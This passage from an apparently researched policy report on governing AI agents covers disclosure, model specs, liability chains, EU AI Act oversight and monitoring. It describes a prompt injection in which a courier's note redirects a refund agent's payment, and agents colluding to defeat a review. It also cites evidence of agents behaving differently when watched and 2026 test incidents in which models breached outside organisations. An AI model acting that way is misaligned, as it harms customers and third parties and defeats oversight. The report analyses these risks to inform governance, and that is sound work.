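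Amazon is asking to know when a visitor is an agent and to decide whether that agent may use the site, but these demands can be considered separately. The case for disclosure is strong, since a store cannot investigate a hijacked agent that looks like Chrome. A right to block agents is harder to justify when the customer has an account and the agent does only what the customer could do, particularly if the store sells a competing service.

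### Signed requests

The AI Agent Index describes how ChatGPT agent uses digital signatures to show websites who sent a request. The agent signs each request with a secret key held by OpenAI and adds a header that names chatgpt.com as the source. The website then looks up OpenAI's public key and checks the signature. This is more reliable than checking the user-agent string, which anyone can copy, because producing a valid signature requires the secret key. ChatGPT agent sometimes sends a user-agent string like Chrome's, but a site can still recognise it by its signature.

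At the end of 2025, ChatGPT agent was the only one of the 30 agents that signed its requests. Signing improves on robots.txt because a site can verify the sender rather than trust a label. A signature shows whose software sent a request, such as a refund claim to a shop, but not which person gave the order, how much the agent may spend, or whether another agent passed on the task.

Signing also has a drawback for developers, because it makes their agents easier to block. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant, and a signature would have made blocking just as easy. ChatGPT-User identified itself, and Amazon barred it with a line in a file. To remove Comet, Amazon had to sue, and it has so far failed. Developers have a reason to avoid identifying their agents as long as doing so mainly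 gets them blocked. Sites could change this by offering signed agents benefits such as access to order histories or fewer security checks.

### Rules addressed to the model

At two in the morning, neither the manager nor anyone at Amazon is watching the refund agent, so only the model can apply a rule. This is one reason to write rules for models as well as for users. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, contains such rules. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which OpenAI's instructions come first, then the developer's, then the user's. The shop is the refund agent's developer, so its $100 cap still applies if a customer tells the agent to ignore it.

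Ranking instructions doesn't help when none of them applies. Suppose a customer wants to return shoes bought for a relative who has since died, and the deadline passed yesterday. A chatbot can express sympathy and refer the customer to an employee, but an agent with nobody to ask has to either give the refund or refuse it.

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 with such gaps in mind. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company argues that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. It removed much of the detailed style guidance and organised the rest around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and OpenAI's firm boundaries and human oversight still apply.

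The revision gives models somewhat more room to interpret. In March, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described benefiting humanity as "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously" and stressed that models should follow the chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result. Under the October version, models should serve what people value, and instructions are "ordinarily" the clearest signal of that. In unusual cases, a model following the October version may conclude that the shop would not want its deadline enforced.

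Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies on judgment more than detailed rules. It explains the reasons behind its guidance and keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as helping to make biological weapons. Usage policies leave open whether an AI agent can be a user. Under the constitution it can, because a user's status depends on their role in the conversation. When Claude directs other agents, it acts as their operator or user, and it should treat instructions from outsiders as information rather than orders. If a shoe supplier's agent writes "refund everyone", Claude should take this as a claim about the shoes and check it.

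Values cover more cases than rules, but they are harder to check. OpenAI began measuring how well its models follow the Model Spec with an earlier version, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*. Two testers counting how often an agent exceeds a $100 cap will get the same number, but they may well disagree about whether refusing the bereaved customer showed too little care or proper faithfulness to the shop. If they disagree on 15 runs in 100, a rise from 80 to 85 acceptable runs may not reflect any improvement in the model. Anthropic's constitution lists among the advantages of rules that they make violations easier to identify.

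In OpenAI's case, the loss is smaller than it first appears, because much of what it retired concerned style. The shop could not have learned from a perfect score on reply format whether its agent overpays. The greater risk is that a company could defend almost any action afterwards by appealing to one of five values. Specific rules are therefore still worth keeping for actions that are costly or hard to undo. One such rule is OpenAI's requirement that Operator ask before a purchase, which testers can score.

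Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, goes further towards rules that outsiders could test. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, in THE Journal, reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. A tester could give the refund agent a return that it can complete only by exceeding its cap, and count how often it gives up. An agent that obeyed would leave the shop with unfinished returns, perhaps including the bereaved customer's. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it was published, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

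## Who is responsible when several companies and several agents are involved

A model may exceed its spending cap, and then someone has to bear the loss. Several companies may have contributed to the error. For example, a shop can buy a refund agent that combines one company's model, another's scaffold and a third's tools, and then add its own settings. Each company has information that the others would need to prevent a bad payment.

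### The chain that the EU AI Act assumes

The EU AI Act divides duties along a value chain, the series of companies through which an AI product reaches its users. A model provider trains a general-purpose model and tells system providers what it can do and where it fails. A system provider turns the model into a product, such as a refund agent for a shop, and writes instructions for using it. The shop, as the deployer, follows those instructions and monitors the system. The refund agent is not high-risk, so most of these duties don't apply to it, but companies divide the work in much the same way.

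This can work well for a fraud classifier. The vendor reports how often the classifier is wrong, and the shop decides whether that is good enough. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps in information between the companies. Model providers have most of the technical expertise, but they cannot foresee every risk that arises when someone connects their model to particular tools. System providers and deployers know the setting but depend on the model provider's assurances about the model. Model providers are still best placed to handle some risks. For instance, a model provider can stop its model from reproducing sensitive training data more reliably than vendors can by each adding their own filter.

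Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, give three reasons why a company at the end of the chain may be unaware of a risk. A supplier may know about the risk but keep it confidential, or may not know that it has created one. The risk may also arise only when the parts are combined. Stricter disclosure rules would help when a supplier is withholding what it knows, but not when it is unaware of the risk.

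### One refund, four companies

Suppose the shop owes a customer a $240 refund for boots. A thief who has found the order number sends an empty parcel under that number and writes in the courier's notes field that the refund should go to a new bank account. The refund agent looks up the parcel with a tracking tool, treats the note as an instruction and pays the thief. The shop's weekly report lists a $240 refund for a real order, so nobody notices until the customer complains.

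| Company | What it knew | What it did not know | How it could have stopped the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How often hidden instructions hijack the model in tests | That this agent pays refunds and reads couriers' notes | Train the model to resist such instructions better |
| Scaffold vendor | That text from tools reaches the model unfiltered | That strangers can write in the notes field | Require approval for any new bank account |
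| Tool maker | That anyone who posts a parcel can add a note | That software with power to pay would read the notes | Remove the notes or label them as untrusted |
| Shop | That it had raised the refund limit from $100 to $300 | That a stranger's text could reach the model | Keep the old limit, or have an employee check |

Any of the four could have prevented the theft, but their safeguards were not independent. The tool maker left the notes unfiltered because it expected its customers to filter them, and the vendor didn't filter them because it expected the model to handle them safely. If the four safeguards had been independent and each had missed one attack in ten, only one attack in 10,000 would have gotten past all of them.

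The payment is also harder to trace in practice than in a table, because the shop needs records of what the agent read and did. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents in their index provide detailed traces of their actions, and another six show summarised reasoning without details of tool calls. Twelve don't let users monitor usage at all, or only tell them when they reach a usage limit. A shop using one of those twelve might never learn that a courier's note caused the payment.

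### Many hands

Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", in which responsibility, control and knowledge are so scattered that no participant sees the whole risk or answers for it. They criticize the Act for expecting companies further down the chain to manage risks using what companies further up disclose. For agents, that information may arrive too late or lack the necessary detail. Even good information is not enough if a company has no technical means to monitor the agent or override its actions. If the shop read every document its suppliers publish, it would still need a log of what reaches the model and a way to hold a payment.

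Toolmakers are the hardest case. They fall outside the Act's main roles because they provide neither a general-purpose model nor an AI system. The Act relies mostly on contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to get information from toolmakers. The AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI, may draft voluntary terms for these contracts. The refund agent is not high-risk, so this arrangement would not cover it. The agent's vendor may also have no contract with the toolmaker. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools, which makes it easier for a shop to add a tool from a company that has never dealt with the vendor.

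Gardhouse and colleagues suggest starting with a central pool, held by the AI Office or another body, of the information that companies already supply under the Act. This could reveal weaknesses that many products share. It would help less in the boots refund case, because the Act requires little information about an agent that is not high-risk and none from the toolmaker about its notes field.

Reed and colleagues instead propose that the business using the AI remain primarily responsible, but that its suppliers also answer for a risk according to how much they contributed to it, knew about it and could have prevented it. On that basis, the scaffold vendor should bear a good share of the $240. It could have introduced an approval step for new bank accounts for all its customers at once, whereas each shop would have to discover the danger for itself. But someone would have to work out these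 shares after every loss, and the necessary records may not exist.

### HubSpot and its customers

HubSpot's Breeze, the template-based agent builder discussed earlier, is an example of this division. It selects the model automatically and supports only OpenAI's models. The finished agent therefore depends on OpenAI's training, HubSpot's templates and software, and the customer's instructions.

Staufer and colleagues call an agent deployed through a platform a joint product of the platform and the customer, neither of which can fully see or control what the other contributes. HubSpot, for example, cannot anticipate every use its customers will find for an agent, and the customers cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

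Breeze agents need approval to act by default, although those that start automatically can run in the background without it. They work mainly on a company's internal databases and tools, which limits the harm they can do elsewhere. HubSpot constrains them through tool permissions and user roles, with little control over content. Permissions alone would not have stopped the boots refund, because the agent was allowed to pay refunds but paid this one to the wrong person.

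Some companies control more of the chain than others. OpenAI supplies both the model and the scaffold for ChatGPT agent and can see the setting in which it runs, so it can coordinate safeguards across all three. Most agent makers rely on another company's model and cannot do this, and none of them has much control over outside tools. Vendors of enterprise agents often leave safeguards to the customer. For seven of the 13 enterprise agents in the index, vendors describe guardrails that customers can set up but document no way of isolating the agent from other systems, though they may tell paying customers more than they publish. Leaving a refund limit to the customer is reasonable because the shop is best placed to choose it, but few shops can test whether a model resists hijacking.

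### Groups that fail when each agent passes

So far the shop has had one agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways groups of agents fail.

**Miscoordination** occurs when agents with the same goal act in incompatible ways. If a customer asks for an $80 refund by email and again by chat, two of the shop's agents may each pay it. Both refunds are within the limit, and either would be correct on its own.

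**Conflict** occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one party without being worse for the other. Suppose a batch of defective shoes has cost $600, and the shop's agent and the supplier's agent must agree how to share the loss. Each has instructions to accept no more than $200. Together they can accept only $400, so they never agree, and the two companies spend $250 each on lawyers before splitting the loss equally. Each company loses $550 instead of $300, although both agents followed their instructions.

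**Collusion** is cooperation where people wanted competition. Pricing agents at two shoe shops might learn that both earn more if neither cuts prices, without anyone telling them to cooperate. Collusion can also defeat a safety check, for example if a shop has one agent review another's refunds and the two start to cooperate. The review can fail even without collusion. Almost all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the reviewer may well have the same blind spots as the agent it reviews.

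In a small experiment on miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving conventions, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they move left. A separate model described each road scene, and the two copies chose what to do. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Copies without this training failed in 2 of 40.

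Either convention works if everyone follows it, so testing one driver against its own country's rules would miss the problem. But the researchers built the clash into the training, and the models are now very old. The agents might also have avoided most of the failures if they could have exchanged a message first. The experiment shows that training each agent to follow its own rules better can make a pair of agents perform worse together, but it can't be used to predict how often this will happen between a shop and its suppliers.

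As an example of conflict, the same report cites GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which groups of agents shared a resource such as a fishing lake. The most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Newer models may do better. Miscoordination should also become less common as agents get better at communicating, but Hammond and colleagues warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because the agents' goals cause these problems.

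### How many agents there are

To hold an agent or its owner responsible, people must be able to tell one agent from another. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a story set in 2030. Someone asks Claude to speed up a home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of small, cheap models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then the small models no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the change. Claude and its copies could count as one agent or eighteen.

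Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which connects each action to a person or company, from "thick" identification, which picks out the agent itself. By agent they mean whatever set of copies and models pursues a stable, coherent set of goals. Thick identification is much harder because copies of one model can have different goals, and models from different companies can act as a unit. An agent may last only a few minutes, or it may last for years while its owner replaces every part of it. Outsiders also have to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, which can mislead them.

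Miscounting agents can matter even in a shop. Suppose the shop lets each agent refund up to $1,000 a night, and one agent makes four copies of itself to clear a backlog. If each copy counts as a separate agent, the five together can refund $5,000. The shop can avoid this by setting one limit for its whole account, which requires only thin identification. Thin identification is also enough for the boots refund, because the shop is answerable for its agent however many copies took part.

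Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identification is not enough, because people cannot foresee or monitor everything their agents do. They compare it to a legal system that could punish Walmart for an employee's killing spree but could not punish the employee. In their view, the law must also give agents their own reasons to behave, and a penalty deters only if it falls on the agent that did wrong. They say agents already change their plans when they meet costs and obstacles, so penalties may work against an agent that knowingly breaks a rule to reach its goal. Penalties would not have helped with the boots, because the agent took the thief's note for a proper instruction and had no reason to expect a penalty.

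The proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and its owners would have to be publicly identified. An action would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. Courts could then deal with one company, however many copies of an agent it contained. The agents in charge would have a reason to give the certificate only to agents that shared their goals, because other agents might waste money that those in charge needed.

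The proposal has practical problems. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for the owners, so a victim could win in court and find that the company cannot pay. They also expect voluntary adoption would not be enough. At the end of 2025, only one of the agents in the index signed its web requests, although signing is a much smaller step than forming a company.

### What older law can already do

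A lawyer might reply that none of this requires new ideas. When a building collapses, courts already deal with an architect, a contractor and several suppliers, none of whom knew everything. Contracts allocate losses in advance. Agency law determines when a business is liable for those who act on its behalf. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the full amount from any party at fault, who can then seek contributions from the others.

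For the customer who returned the boots, this view is largely right. The shop owed her $240 and paid someone else, so it still owes her the money. She doesn't need to know that a tracking tool exists. A United Nations model law on automated contracting, which Reed and colleagues cite, similarly makes a business responsible for transactions its automated system makes, unless the other party knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. Under such a rule, an honest customer could keep an overly generous discount from the agent, but someone who had tricked the agent into offering it could not.

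The shop will find it harder to recover its loss from the other companies. Its contract with the scaffold vendor may cap what the vendor has to pay, and it may have no contract with the toolmaker. Without a contract, it would usually have to show that a company failed to take reasonable care. Reed and colleagues stress that responsibility for agents and machines depends on which risks were foreseeable, and many of an AI agent's actions are not foreseeable. Hijacking is an easier case because CAISI was publishing tests of it in January 2025, so a vendor could hardly claim that it was unforeseeable. But few shops would sue three companies over $240, even if the same weakness had cost a thousand other shops the same amount.

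Joint liability works less well when a group fails and nobody was careless. Hammond and colleagues think joint liability could help divide responsibility among several agents, but only once the law has settled who is liable for each one. They note that there is little case law on what developers and users should expect of agents. In the earlier example of agents that spread a false alarm about defective shoes, every company may have taken reasonable care, in which case there would be no fault to divide. Product liability, which can apply without carelessness, might cover some of the losses. The shop and its supplier could also agree beforehand who pays for refunds after a false warning, so they would not have to decide which agent was wrong. Other shops that acted on the warning may have no such agreement with the supplier, and would probably have to bear their own losses.

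## One assessment before release, for systems that act before it and change after it

Contracts and courts settle who pays for a bad refund afterwards. Regulators try to prevent the harm, and for most products they require a check before sale. A kettle manufacturer tests its design against the safety rules, declares that the kettle complies and starts selling it. The kettles it has sold stay as they were, and if it later changes the design in a way that affects safety, it assesses the kettle again.

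The EU AI Act applies this pattern to high-risk systems, which include the agent that decides which customers may pay in instalments but not the refund agent. From December 2027, the instalment agent's vendor must assess it against the Act's requirements, declare that it complies and register it in an EU database before selling it. No authority has to approve the agent first. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act mostly relies on providers to assess their own systems and requires an outside assessor only in limited cases.

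### The date on which the pattern depends

Under the Act, "placing on the market" means making an AI system or a general-purpose model available on the EU market for the first time. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models counts downloads, cloud services and integration into an application as ways of doing this. "Putting into service" applies only to systems and means supplying one for first use, either to a deployer or for the provider's own use in the EU.

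After that date, only a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Here is how the definition might apply to the instalment agent:

| Change | Who makes it | New assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| It also ranks returns staff by their mistakes | The shop | Yes, because the purpose changes |
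| It gets a tool for reading customers' emails | The shop | Only if this affects compliance and the vendor had not planned for it |
| It may grant $2,000 of credit instead of $500 | The shop | The same test applies, since the purpose stays the same |
| A new model version replaces the old one under the same name | The model's developer | The same test applies, but the vendor may not know about the change |
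| Its memory fills with notes on past customers | Nobody in particular | Unclear, because nobody decided to change anything |

The last two rows cause the most trouble. A kettle manufacturer knows when it has changed the kettle, but the agent's vendor could test its product in March and, without changing it, sell something that behaves differently in April. The agent's surroundings can change too, for example when customers learn which excuses the agent accepts.

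The rules for general-purpose models have a separate test for changes, which is even less sensitive to what an agent can do. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the earlier example model, trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, that threshold is 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Connecting the model to a bank account would use no training compute, and training it further on a billion tokens of the shop's own returns would use 6 × 10^20 FLOP, one five-thousandth of the threshold.

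The Act does require some deployers to make a further assessment. A shop that uses AI to judge creditworthiness must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before it starts. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for this assessment, and that deployers must update the assessment if relevant elements change during use. Gardhouse and colleagues still regard it as a one-off or periodic exercise, while an agent's behaviour may shift between reviews.

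### Human oversight under Article 14

A person who watches the system could notice such shifts. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, and interpret, override or reverse its output. They must also have a stop button or similar control that halts the system in a safe state.

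Overseeing a classifier that scores credit applications is ordinary office work. An employee sees a low score, reads the file and decides whether to follow the score. The score has no effect until the employee acts on it.

Suppose instead that the instalment agent handles 300 applications overnight and takes 20 steps on each. An employee who spent ten seconds checking each step would need almost 17 hours. Checking only the 300 final decisions, at a minute each, would take five hours, but a decision can look sound even if the agent read the wrong customer's bank statement before making it. The supervisor has to understand how a series of steps is developing, which is harder than judging whether one answer is right.

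Stopping the agent is harder too. Gardhouse and colleagues note that an automatic stop works only if someone can specify its trigger in advance, and that undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to. If the agent is halted after telling a customer that the credit is approved but before recording the repayment plan, the shop has promised credit without a repayment plan on record.

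Gardhouse and colleagues describe the assumptions behind Article 14 as naive. That is a little harsh, because the article also says oversight should match a system's autonomy and lets vendors build that oversight into the product. A vendor could make the agent pause before any step that is hard to undo, as OpenAI did with Operator. An employee would then have far fewer steps to check, but may read them less carefully after approving 200 in a row.

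The shop's duties are weaker. It must assign oversight to competent people and follow the vendor's instructions. But Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty on deployers to implement the vendor's oversight measures, so the shop could leave a well-designed pause switched off.

### The test incidents of 2026

A check just before release also assumes that a system can do little harm until then. In 2026, models being tested at three companies reached outside organisations' systems.

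| Developer | Date | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 2026 | RubyGems, a registry of software packages, froze sign-ups on 12 May, kept them closed for four days and deleted over 500 malicious files |
| OpenAI | July 2026 | A breach of part of the infrastructure of the sharing platform Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Summer 2026 | Unauthorised access to three organisations |
| Google | Disclosed 18 September 2026 | Access to the systems of three companies |

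The RubyGems figures come from Ruby Central, which runs the registry, and appear in The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the site, but said they did so for harmless tasks and to gather public information.

None of these organisations had bought the system that reached them. The shop can read a vendor's documents and decide not to use an agent, but Hugging Face had no such choice, and no instructions for use would have protected it.

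### Whether the AI Office can act on a model under test

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), it can demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Lawyers disagree about whether it can use these powers on a model that is not yet on the market.

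The Commission thinks the duties start long before release. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes its view that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the large pre-training run until retirement. The Commission's 2025 guidelines, as quoted by PPC Land, use the same starting point and treat the provider's later development work as part of the same lifecycle. Starting early also makes practical sense, because a developer cannot have assessed a model's risks by the release date unless it began earlier, and the Act already requires it to notify the Commission during training if the model will cross the compute threshold.

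Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around placing products on the market and putting them into service. He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. Article 2(8) supports his caution by excluding research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think this exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's powers.

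The exclusion has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. A laboratory test in which the system accidentally escapes into another company's network fits that definition poorly.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, examines the neighbouring question of models that a company uses only internally. The strongest argument that the Act covers them has three steps:

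1. Companies mostly use their internal models inside systems, such as a coding agent with tools and permissions.
2. When a company makes that system available to its own staff in the EU, it is arguably putting the system into service.
3. Under recital 97 of the Act, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service has placed the model on the market.

Pistillo recognises that the Act exempts a model or system developed and used solely for scientific research, and that testing before internal deployment arguably falls outside it too. The Commission reads the Act as also covering internal use if the process is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects people's rights. However, its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

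On Pistillo's account, the Act would probably apply to a coding agent that a developer's European staff use every day, but not to the same model in a security test the week before. This hurts the Commission's case, since all the known incidents happened during tests. Its case would be better if the model was already on sale, because the company could not easily rely on an exclusion for testing before release. That may have been true of one of the two models in the Hugging Face breach, which Stan describes as OpenAI's flagship.

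The wording of Article 2(8) favours the critics, but their reading has an odd result. If a developer discovered during testing that its model had broken into another company, and decided never to release it, the model would never have been on the market. The developer might therefore have owed no duties under the Act when the model did most harm.

Even if the Commission won, its remedies would still be designed for products, and it cannot withdraw a model that nobody can buy. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and moved on to another. He suggests that regulators clarify what they could require instead, such as limits on internet access until the developer has fixed the problem.

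### RubyGems and the Commission's questions

The duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office has applied since August 2025, a year before the power to fine took effect. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that the company had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with OpenAI. Independent security researchers had made the RubyGems incident public.

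This does not prove that OpenAI broke the law, because the Act leaves some doubt about how serious an incident must be before it must be reported. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) considers the Hugging Face breach reportable but thinks future incidents may not be.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. By late November the Commission had asked for further information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models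 are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites people familiar with the matter who say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This would let the Commission focus on what the companies did to prevent an escape, without treating the test itself as a product. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies.

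### Checks before staff use

Developers can add earlier checks without waiting for this dispute to end. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. It also describes safety cases, which use evidence to argue that the risks are acceptable.

The first of these reviews matters because staff can use a model for months before its release. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before it was released. He also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the best internal models are on average about two months ahead of public ones. A model that writes a company's software for two months can do a lot of damage before an assessment at release would catch the problem.

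But a review between research and staff use would not have prevented a breach during research. To prevent one, developers need to limit what a model can reach during testing and check those limits before the test begins. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a model passes, so outsiders have to trust its judgement.

California's Senate Bill 53 puts part of this into law by requiring large frontier developers to explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from "the internal use" of their models. This wording is clearer than anything in the EU Act, as Pistillo observes, and it avoids much of the argument about when a model reaches the market. But the duty covers only catastrophes, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A four-day freeze at RubyGems is far below that threshold, even if it is a useful warning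 of something worse.

### Monitoring after release

Someone also has to find out what a system does once it is in use. NIST, the US standards agency, published a report on monitoring deployed AI systems in 2026, but the agency cannot require companies to act on it. The EU Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's life. Where relevant, the data must cover how the system interacts with other AI systems, so the duty is one of the few in the Act that fits multi-agent systems as written.

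To help detect silent model updates, the shop could run the same 200 simulated applications through its agent every night. If the agent normally handles about 196 correctly and one night handles only 184, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the shop can stop using the agent until it knows what changed. The test would not reveal problems outside those 200 cases, so the shop would also need to monitor real work, for example by counting customers' complaints and payments to new bank accounts.

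Monitoring real work can also catch behavior that tests before release miss. Gardhouse and colleagues cite evidence that agents can follow instructions when they expect to be watched and behave differently otherwise. A good test result may therefore be weak evidence of how an agent behaves in ordinary use, although monitoring has the same weakness if the agent can detect it.

### Approving changes in advance

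Makers of medical software have long faced a version of this problem. Suppose a company sells a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans and wants to retrain it as hospitals buy new scanners. Patients may wait for improvements if every significant update needs new authorisation, but without any further review, the original authorisation soon gives little assurance about the program in use.

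In December 2022 the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approve planned changes along with the device. The company submits a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's guidance of December 2024, the plan has three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the company intends to make
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, retraining, tests, pass marks and release of each update
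- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together

The company can then retrain its stroke program without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use. If an update misses the pass mark, the company cannot release it under the plan.

Under the EU Act's looser version of the same idea, a change that the provider planned for in its original assessment is not a substantial modification. But the vendor of the instalment agent assesses itself, so it could describe its future changes generously without any regulator having agreed to them beforehand.

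An FDA-style plan would suit some changes to this agent. The plan could let the vendor switch to a new model version if the agent first completed 3,000 simulated applications without granting unauthorized credit. That would give 95% confidence that such errors occur in fewer than one in 1,000 applications like those in the test. The plan could also let the shop raise the credit limit up to a stated maximum.

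Tools are harder to cover. If the shop can switch ten tools on or off, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and running 3,000 applications on each would take about three million runs. Testing the tools one at a time would take far fewer runs but would miss dangers that arise only in combination, such as when one tool brings in a stranger's text and another pays out money. A workable plan would probably have to limit the shop to a short list of approved combinations.

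The plan also binds only the company that holds it. A model developer could change the model without notice unless its contract with the vendor forbade this, and a supplier could replace its own agent at any time. The approach is a poor match for agents sold for "any back-office task", because they have no fixed use for a regulator to hold them to. With a stroke program, the FDA can check that an update hasn't changed what the program is for.

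## How long updates take, and why

Regulators seldom plan changes to their own rules in advance, as the FDA lets companies do with updates to medical devices, so drafting usually starts only after a new form of AI system comes into wide use. Singapore, NIST and China have each drafted documents in response to new forms several times, and the dates of those documents give a rough measure of the delay.

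### Three issuers and their successive instruments

The table shows the number of months from a form's starting date to the instrument's date. For classifiers the starting date is January 1998, for chatbots it is November 2022, and for agents it is January 2025, when OpenAI released Operator. Synthetic media, such as faked videos of real people, fit none of these forms, so their count starts in late 2017, when the word "deepfake" appeared.

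| Issuer | Instrument | Form | Date | Lag in months | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | General AI framework | Classifier | January 2019, revised January 2020 | About 250 | Finished, voluntary |
| Singapore | Generative AI framework | Chatbot | May 2024 | 18 | Finished, voluntary |
| Singapore | Agent framework | Agent | January 2026 | 12 | Finished, voluntary |
| NIST | AI Risk Management Framework | Classifier | January 2023 | 300 | Finished, voluntary |
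| NIST | Generative AI profile | Chatbot | July 2024 | 20 | Finished, voluntary |
| NIST | Request for information on agents | Agent | January 2026 | 12 | Start of a project |
| NIST | Agent initiative | Agent | February 2026 | 13 | Start of a project |
| China | Recommendation algorithm rules | Classifier | December 2021 | About 290 | Finished, binding |
| China | Synthetic media rules | None of the four | November 2022 | About 60 | Finished, binding |
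| China | Generative AI rules | Chatbot | July 2023 | 8 | Finished, binding |
| China | Proposed rules on human-like services | Chatbot | December 2025 | 37 | Draft |

China issued binding rules on generative AI in less than half the time that Singapore and NIST needed for voluntary documents, even though voluntary guidance is supposed to be quicker. China had a head start because its synthetic media rules, issued a few days before ChatGPT's release, already covered programs that imitate a person in conversation. On a generous count, then, its lag for chatbots was zero. But the synthetic media rules rely heavily on labels and identity checks, which do little about a chatbot that gives bad advice.

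Singapore was the first to complete a formal framework for AI agents. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) dates it to 22 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Raji and Bashir knew of no other formal framework written for agents, and point out that neither the EU nor the United States had one.

### Moving the starting date

The lags for classifiers are the least reliable because different people could reasonably choose different starting dates. Singapore's general framework came about 27 years after FICO launched its card fraud system, but only about a year after the press reported that dozens of retailers were scoring customers who return goods.

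Agents have the same problem on a smaller scale. Raji and Bashir cite a KPMG survey in which 11% of organisations had deployed agents in the first quarter of 2025 and 42% in the third. If 42% counts as wide use, the lag is measured from about September 2025. If use by hobbyists is enough, it is measured from March 2023, when the program AutoGPT appeared. The last column below is for a framework that a US bank regulator issued in November 2026.

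| Starting date for agents | Singapore, January 2026 | US bank examiners, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023, AutoGPT | 34 months | 44 months |
| January 2025, Operator | 12 months | 22 months |
| September 2025, KPMG's 42% | 4 months | 14 months |

Singapore is ten months ahead in every row, so comparisons between issuers for the same form are reliable. Comparisons between forms are less reliable because they depend on when each form came into wide use. Singapore seems to have sped up, from 18 months for generative AI to 12 for agents, but it did not if agents were in wide use before July 2024.

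### A request for information is not a rule

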